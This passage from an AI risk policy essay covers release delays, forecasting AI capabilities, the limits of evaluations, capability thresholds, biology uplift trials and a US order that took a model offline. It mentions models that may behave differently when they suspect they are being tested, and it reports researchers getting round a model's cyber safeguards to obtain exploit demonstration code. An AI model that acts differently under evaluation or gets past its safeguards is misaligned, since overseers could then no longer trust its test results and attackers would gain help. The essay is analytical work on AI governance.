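In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They chose this for simplicity, and admit that early adoption might reveal misuses sooner. Gans (2024) focuses on this possibility in a reply, arguing that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, delay postpones the discovery, and it is generally better to adopt faster and respond to problems as they appear. The argument is stronger when people can stop using a system that turns out badly. Under the rule, waiting has a low q if nobody learns anything while the model is unused.

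A small release can sometimes overcome this objection. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, with a monthly benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 1,000, would learn nothing from waiting alone. It gives the model to a twentieth of its customers for a month, forgoing 9.5 units of benefit. If the model is dangerous, assume the trial has an even chance of revealing this after a twentieth of the harm, leaving 950 to avert. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the trial is better than a full release when 0.5 × 950 × p is greater than 9.5, so p must again be above 2%. But this calculation assumes that harm grows with the number of users, and a model that lets one person start an epidemic could do all its damage during the trial.

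*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A firm expands a technology step by step and cannot reverse the expansion. It learns from each step and from the passage of time, since some side effects appear only after a technology has been in use for a while. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it bears too little of the harm or takes too much of the gain.

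Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit that changes with the evidence. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology by each date if it were in charge and had only its own information, and makes that the maximum. The firm can go slower. Because the firm is more eager to expand than society is, a decision to slow down usually means that it has seen bad news or wants to be able to respond if some arrives, and society benefits from that too. They proved that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee across everything the firm might know or want. If the technology can expand only in fixed steps, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would not later have reason to replace. The proof does not establish how fast is too fast for AI, because the regulator still has to supply its own estimates of harm and benefit.

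### Delay has victims

Waiting can also kill people, and these deaths are easy to overlook because nobody knows who the victims are. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, tried to count the deaths caused by one large precaution. After the meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan stopped all nuclear power production within 14 months. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only 15% in Chugoku, which had used little nuclear power. This difference helped the researchers separate the effect of prices from other changes across the country.

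The study used monthly records from Japan's 21 largest cities between 2007 and 2014. A 10% price rise led households to use about 3% less electricity, and people cut back more in winter than in summer. Most homes in these cities relied on electricity for heating. Each full day below freezing already raised the death rate by about 0.7% compared with a mild day. Higher prices made that increase larger but had no detectable effect on deaths at other temperatures, as one would expect if people were dying because they had turned down the heating.

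Neidell and colleagues attributed 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The 21 cities contain 28% of the population, and if the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total was over 4,500. The evacuation after the accident caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and one projection puts the eventual deaths from radiation at 130. (The researchers published a revised version in 2021 as *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*; the figures here are from the 2019 paper.)

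The national total is an extrapolation, and expensive oil also pushed up prices in 2012. The comparison is a bigger problem, because closing the other reactors could not undo the deaths that the accident had already caused. The closures should be judged by how many deaths from future accidents they prevented, which the study does not estimate. Even so, the figures are strong evidence against the closures. If another accident would have killed about as many people as the first, the closures had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to save as many lives as they took. The balance would look different if a much worse accident was likely, or after counting harms such as the loss of people's homes.

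The rule already includes these deaths in B, so an advocate of caution who leaves them out is using too low a value for B. If including them raises B from 10 to 50, the break-even chance rises from 2% to 10%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a much larger claim about the victims of delay. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could cure ageing. People now have about 40 years left on average. If success would give them 1,400 years, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

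That figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay varies with the starting risk and is usually no more than a few years. It is short if safety work is very fast, because little time is needed, and also if it is very slow, because waiting then achieves so little. (If the starting risk is extreme and safety hardly improves at all, the best choice is never to launch.)

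Bostrom counts only people alive today. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that this view is correct, though it might be part of a better one. His earlier essay *Astronomical Waste*, which *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* summarises and disputes, also counted future generations. On that view, extinction would be so great a loss that preventing it matters far more than getting the benefits sooner. People who agree about p and q can still reach opposite decisions, because L differs between the two views.

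Bostrom and Gan also disagree about when to pause. Bostrom often favours moving quickly until the powerful system exists and then pausing briefly, because researchers can learn most from that system. In Gan's main example an early pause is better, because what researchers learn protects every later model. Pausing for a year at the start, and using the freed computing power for safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Gan also tried a version in which research productivity triples as models improve, while half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start the pause is then month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, only slightly lower than the 30% left by pausing at the start.

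### Delays that do not end

The option value of waiting depends on being able to change course, and a delay can be hard to end. After the Fukushima accident, Japan did not restart a reactor under its new safety rules until August 2015, more than four years later. Bostrom warns that a pause on AI meant to be short could harden into a permanent ban. He also warns that a pause could come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help.

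The rule can include this risk if T is the average length of the delay rather than the announced length. If a one-month pause has a one-in-ten chance of lasting ten years, the average delay is 12.9 months. With the other numbers unchanged, the loss from waiting is 129, and the break-even chance rises from 2% to about 26%. After a little over eight years, the loss from a permanent ban equals the loss from the disaster.

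A pause should have an end date, or a test result that would end it, set before it begins. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 ended, and its large training run restarted soon afterwards. But a company losing money every week has a strong reason to start again. Lawmakers may have no such reason to lift a ban, particularly if voters would blame them for a disaster and would never notice the benefits they had missed. The risk of an endless delay is therefore a better argument against a general ban than against a company's decision to spend another month testing.

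### When nobody can name p

The rule can often settle a decision without an exact value for p. In the original example, one colleague who puts the danger at 5% and another who puts it at 50% should both wait, because both estimates are above the break-even chance of 2%. Their disagreement affects the decision only if one estimate is above the break-even chance and the other is below it. The developer can sometimes lower the break-even chance by holding back only the most dangerous functions. If this reduces the monthly cost from 10 to 1, waiting is worthwhile at any chance above 0.2%, and people who disagree about p may be able to agree that it is higher than that.

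The value of q may be just as hard to estimate. Gan considers a regulator that wants to promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In the example, safety research has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of 57. Even if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety, that takes at least 17.2 of the 30 available months. If the research is less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. A regulator that cannot rule out such low productivity should therefore not make both promises.

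Another approach is to look for a choice that is tolerable across many futures, without assigning them probabilities. Analysts using methods such as robust decision making test each option in a wide range of futures, find where it fails, and then try to improve it. The table applies this approach to the developer's choice, assuming that shelving the model for five years would prevent the harm completely. The entries are losses.

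| | Not dangerous | Dangerous, and a month's delay averts the harm | Dangerous, and a month's delay does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Delay one month** | 10 | 10 | 1,010 |
| **Shelve for five years** | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The one-month delay is best or nearly best in the first two futures. In the third, it costs 410 more than shelving the model. Releasing now can cost 990 more than the best choice, and shelving can cost 600 more. Someone with no view about p could reasonably choose the delay. Because the delay is weak in the third future, the next step is to look for something that would help there, such as a quick way to withdraw the model.

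In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to governments' preparations for AI disasters. They collected scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, choosing them for variety instead of likelihood. They then rated how useful various government powers would be in each scenario, and ranked the powers under five different goals. One goal was to help in as many futures as possible without backfiring, and another was to protect against only the worst futures.

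Most of the goals led to nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this result holds up, governments could begin preparing before they agree on the odds. It is tentative because the researchers had rated only 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice. The choice of scenarios matters too. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American emergency planning exercise were about terrorism, which skewed the preparations that followed.

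No method can test an option against a future that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose having one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The American terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind direction. Separating the two jobs should make people less likely to mistake a gripping story for a likely one. Writing out a vague fear in detail can also make it less frightening, if the feared event turns out to require many unlikely steps. The underwriters' figures for AI would still be partly guesswork, but a developer with a break-even chance of 2% would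 only need them to be accurate enough to distinguish 0.2% from 20%.

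## How far AI capabilities can be predicted

The argument for restraint assumes that nobody knows the full range of a system's capabilities when the decision has to be made. How true this is depends on what people are trying to predict. A model's average performance over many tasks follows a fairly steady trend, but it is much harder to predict whether the next model will have a particular skill, such as breaking out of a browser. Even after a model is finished, testers can miss things it can do. People often confuse these problems and treat a reliable trend in average performance as evidence that dangerous skills will also appear at predictable times.

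### Average performance

Developers can predict a language model's loss quite well before training it. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and it falls smoothly as developers add computing power, training data and parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted that this pattern had held across a more than ten-million-fold range of scale.

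People who want to track skills rather than loss combine test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Anthropic calculated a version of the index for its own models, partly from internal benchmarks. The models' scores rose in a nearly straight line, by about 15.5 points a year, until Claude Mythos Preview jumped above it in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis that reads the scores off Anthropic's graph, puts the jump at about 8 points in two months, which would have taken six months on the earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend.

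It is hard to tell from only a few models whether a trend has changed. Anthropic estimated that the new pace was 1.9 times the old pace if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, many researchers thought that some skills appeared without warning as models grew. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models didn't show the same improvement until they reached 68 billion.

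Another example was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested its design might be to blame. Google later did better than guessing with a 540-billion-parameter model, without the design change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argued a year later that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If errors on different steps are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy on one step raised to the tenth power.

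| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

If a model must get all ten steps of a task right to pass, raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% gives it only one and a half more correct steps on average, but raises its score from about 11% to 60%. A model with 50% accuracy on each step would probably score zero on a test of a hundred such tasks, and so would appear to lack the skill completely.

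Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps became smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

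Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, overstated the result when it took it to mean that artificial general intelligence would be foreseeable. An attacker who needs ten steps in a row to take over a network would still go from succeeding about one time in nine to three times in five, even though each step had improved smoothly. Someone could have predicted the change by measuring the steps, but only after working out which steps the attack needed.

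The scoring rule doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that by November 2026 researchers had seen sharp changes both under smooth measures and in models' internal workings during training. In one case, small language models suddenly became better at using earlier parts of a text when they formed components that copy whatever followed a phrase the last time it appeared. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

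Smooth measures make improvement with scale less irregular, but they do not make most skills predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. Larger models do worse on some tasks, and on others they get worse before they get better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) warns that a predictable pattern in one experimental set-up may not hold in another. Its evidence comes from existing models and methods, so better techniques might still find regularities that current ones have missed.

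Some ways of forecasting a particular skill are promising. Researchers can give small models extra training on a task, see how much sooner the skill appears, and use the pattern to predict whether a larger model will have it without the extra training. This has worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which helps with predicting the next model but not one several generations away. Most claims that a model's internals gave early warning of a skill are weaker evidence, because researchers found the warning sign after training, when they already knew what the model had learned.

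The original dispute has therefore narrowed. Few of the 2022 examples are good evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden leaps in capability are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of prediction because its cyber capabilities were dangerous enough that Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gathered the public evidence.

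The researchers combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Some contain tasks that no model could complete, so they adjusted the scores. On a test with 898 flaws, for example, they treated 65% as full marks, because attackers probably could not use the other 35% to run their own code.

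Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two models had looked roughly equal in earlier comparisons, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several tests had become too easy to show a difference between them.

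Someone relying on the trend in April would have expected this level of skill around November. A seven-month error is modest for a general forecast of AI progress but large for a hospital that needs a year to replace its old software.

The evidence on vulnerability discovery, meaning finding the flaws in the first place, was less clear. No benchmark for it was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million worth of free use of its model for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

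A result from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this doubt. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was notably better than the earlier tools.

Curl is only one project, and an unusual one. The result suggests that earlier tools had already found most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl, but it is weak evidence about code that nobody had scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that its predecessors had been very good too. Its clearer advantages were fewer false reports and better judgment of which flaws were serious. A company trying to predict its next model's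 "cyber capabilities" therefore has to predict at least two things, how well the model will find flaws and how well it will judge them, and one may surprise the company more than the other.

### Forecasters' records

Over the 18 months to October 2026, most people who forecast AI progress expected too little. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

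In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts on the same panel. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level Todd had not expected until about 2030. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

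An index of general ability can rise in a nearly straight line while forecasts for a single benchmark miss by three years, partly because a benchmark covers only a short stretch of the range of difficulty. Scores barely move while models are too weak for the benchmark, then climb quickly once models reach the right level. A small mistake about the pace of progress can then produce a very large mistake about the score on a given date. Todd's related explanation is that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. In early 2025, Todd was also unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one.

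Anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and revenue, so these misses are closer to one big mistake than to dozens of separate ones. They are still evidence that forecasters were too confident, but weaker evidence that the next forecast will also be too low, since people can adjust. Todd had adjusted by the end of 2025, and now thinks that one forecast, of the leading companies' revenue, may turn out too high.

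Forecasts of fast progress have sometimes been wrong too. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid development. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

### What a test can miss

Once a model exists, people can test its capabilities instead of forecasting them, but tests show that a model can do something more reliably than they show that it can't. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a test as setting a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to use it.

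Elicitation means getting the most out of a model through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. It can make a large difference. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and procedures, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

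Less specialised changes can have the same effect. Models became much better at adding large numbers when people told them to work step by step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, compares such cases to a child who fails a test because the question was confusingly worded.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not strong evidence that an ability is missing. This seems right about a quick test, but too pessimistic about a thorough one. If skilled people with full access to a model try 300 times, in varied ways, and never succeed, then methods like theirs probably work less than 1% of the time. Their failure would also be good evidence about misuse, as long as likely attackers have less skill and worse access than the testers did.

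A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. If the true rate is one in a thousand, 300 attempts will all fail about 74% of the time, but an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. Some researchers try to estimate this risk by measuring how close a model comes to harmful behaviour on a small sample of requests and extrapolating to many more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that such estimates can extend to about a thousand times as many requests as the sample contains.

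Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test from how they behave in use.

Many AI companies hope to get a warning from weaker versions of a dangerous skill. For example, a model might learn to attack badly protected systems well before it could attack hardened ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if the gap between the two skills is wide enough for someone to run a test in between. A better set of tools, like the one given to GPT-4 Turbo, could also suddenly improve both skills at once, so that the warning arrives at the same time as the danger.

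### A model's best and its usual performance

A single successful attack proves that a model can carry it out, but not that it can do so reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google, examines this difference on tasks that most people find easy. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, with tasks such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

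*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Some of this drop comes from the same arithmetic as in the ten-step task, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time.

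The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and they chose failures that people would find absurd. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will make mistakes in, say, a text-only legal task.

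When judging how dangerous a model is, it matters whether its user can fail repeatedly without serious consequences. Someone searching for a software flaw on their own computer can let a model fail a hundred times, so the relevant measure is its best performance. An intruder inside a closely watched network may be caught after one mistake and would need a reliable model. A defender who lets a model decide which messages to block would also need reliability, so a model good enough to help find flaws may still be unsuitable for this job.

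### Surprises in both directions

One objection to the first premise is that a new model may also be less capable than people feared. Opus 4.7 was no further ahead than expected from the old trend, curl's maintainers were unimpressed, and some skills get worse as models grow.

The objection is correct, and it is one reason why the first premise cannot justify restraint by itself. But surprises in opposite directions do not necessarily cancel out. Suppose forecasters expect a new model to be six months of progress short of a dangerous level, and their errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in either direction. If the standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is three months, the chance that the model has reached the dangerous level is about 2%. If it is six months, the chance is about 16%. This increase would change the decision of a developer whose break-even chance is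 10%, even though the chance of an equally large disappointment has grown just as much.

Greater uncertainty can also lower the estimated chance of danger. If forecasters expect the model to be six months past the dangerous level, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the chance that it is dangerous from about 98% to 84%. Poor forecasts therefore justify more caution mainly with models that people expect to be safe.

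How much these limits on prediction matter depends on the decision. A government planning its security budget or a new law can work from the general trend, as long as it leaves room for error. Judging by Mythos Preview, that margin should be at least several months for cyber skills, and possibly more than a year. A developer about to start a large training run needs forecasts of particular skills, which are not yet possible. It can instead test the model at intervals during training, and secure the laboratory before the first worrying result. Testing only at the end would be too late if the model could do harm during development.

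Underestimating a model's capabilities is easier to correct when the developer releases it on its own servers, because the developer can test it again when someone invents a better technique and then restrict access. Once a developer publishes the model's parameters, it can no longer restrict access, and other people can keep finding better ways to draw out the model's capabilities for years. The developer therefore has to judge the model by what it might do with tools that do not exist yet, as well as by what its own testers managed to make it do.

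## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

Tests of an AI model are often inconclusive. The model does well enough to worry its developer, but nobody has shown that it could help someone do serious harm. What the developer should do next depends on who has the burden of proof.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic and OpenAI have used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections are due. Each company applies those protections if its tests cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. This rule falls between letting developers release a model freely unless someone proves it is dangerous and barring release until they prove it is safe.

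| | Tests show the model is above the threshold | Tests leave the question open | Tests show the model is below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Restrict only on proof of danger** | Restrict | Release freely | Release freely |
| **Proceed only on proof of safety** | Hold back | Hold back | Release freely |
| **Act when danger cannot be ruled out** | Add protections before release | Add protections before release | Release with ordinary protections |

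Under the third rule, a developer who can't rule out a dangerous capability has to add protections but doesn't have to shelve the model. This makes it practical to act on a doubt, but the rule depends on the protections working. If users can easily get around them, the third rule is hardly different from the first.

More models now fall into the middle column. A researcher who helped run a large biology trial explained why in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Companies could once point out that their models scored lower than human experts on biology tests. Then, in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't prove that a model can help someone make a virus, but companies have lost their easiest evidence that it can't.

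### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to take specific measures if a model reaches a specific threshold. Anthropic made such promises in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes how the policy worked in its first real test. In outline, such a commitment has six steps.

1. The developer describes a harm and who might cause it. One of Anthropic's examples was a person with a basic science background making a biological weapon.
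2. It sets a threshold. Anthropic's was a model that could "substantially increase" such a person's ability to obtain, produce or use the weapon.
3. It decides which protections are due at the threshold, and builds them before a model gets there.
4. It tests each new model.
5. If the tests show that the model is above the threshold, or leave the question open, the developer puts the protections in place before release.
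6. It keeps testing, and can relax the protections if later results show that the model didn't need them.

None of these steps requires forecasting when the dangerous ability will arrive, which helps because people have predicted particular skills badly. But someone has to decide what "substantially" means and whether a model meets that standard. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ considerably, and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. The commitments are also voluntary. Anthropic judged its own compliance and later dropped its promise to pause training.

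### Three precautionary ratings

Anthropic reached the fifth step in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company had run trials to measure whether the model, without its safeguards, would help a novice trying to make a biological weapon more than older models or Google would. Biosecurity experts graded the results, and people using Opus 4 did significantly better. The trials did not settle whether a novice could go on to make a weapon. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

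Anthropic released Opus 4 anyway, with stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests and answers, blocked questions that someone building a biological weapon might ask. The company aimed them only at weapons that might cause something like a pandemic, so most customers would hardly notice the classifiers. It also removed users who kept trying to defeat the safeguards, and improved its security against thieves other than national governments.

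OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for High models as a precaution. These included systems that monitor conversations about biology and can block an answer.

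In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. It had done well on hacking exercises and simulated networks, which are easier targets than a well-defended company. OpenAI did not know whether the model could carry out a whole attack on a real target without help. The company routed risky-looking requests to a weaker model and offered fuller access to security workers who verified their identity.

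### What happened in the laboratory

A much larger test later included Opus 4. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, which included Opus 4 and later GPT-5, ran without their safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

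Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Models often made mistakes about genetic sequences and materials, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

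This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance would have required more than 600 participants. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

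The same result would lead to different decisions under different rules. A regulator that restricts models only on a statistically significant result would have had an almost two-in-three chance of letting through a model that doubled the odds. A regulator that requires proof of safety would have to decide whether a possible increase of 2.6 times is small enough to ignore, and Anthropic's word "substantially" doesn't specify a threshold.

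Studies of planning and analysis have found much larger effects than studies of laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study was small and only partly randomised, since ten of its 57 participants alternated working with and without AI. The AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is harder to reconcile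 with the trial by Hong and colleagues.

Earlier studies do not settle the matter. According to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild improvement in planning biological threats, too small to be statistically significant. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested novices on laboratory work, but the pilot was too small to give a significant result either way.

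So the biology warnings of 2025 were probably wrong, at least about novices working alone. They were still reasonable, because the evidence available that May suggested danger and Anthropic could act on it without delaying the model. The trial also left out people with more training, who may achieve more with the same help.

A null result from a trial of 2025 models does not rule out a dangerous capability in 2026 models. The trial's participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. This is the company's own assessment, which a new trial could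 check. Of the old trial's results, the baseline carries over best: about one novice in 15 completed the core tasks without AI.

OpenAI's caution about GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capabilities in February 2026 looks more justified in hindsight. Within two months, Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, and in September OpenAI confirmed the higher Critical rating for Astra. Those were different models, so this does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. But at worst, OpenAI's safeguards were a few months early, and METR argues in its post that companies should build safeguards early because they take months to develop and refine.

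### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners doing defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to switch both off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. Jassy then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it and stressed that other companies' models were also a concern. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least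 five other companies also contacted officials.

The two sides give different accounts of the next day. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m. and given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

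Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model. The legal basis was doubtful because people use such models remotely, and export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access.

#### The evidence

Lutnick's letter named the people the government feared but did not explain why it thought they could misuse the models. Officials were worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published in The Straits Times. The letter did not say why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*,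 also in The Straits Times. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

Anthropic then studied Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

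A senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. That does not contradict Anthropic, because the agency could have confirmed that the bypass worked without showing that it gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Whether the order prevented harm depends more on whether the bypass gave attackers something new than on whether it worked.

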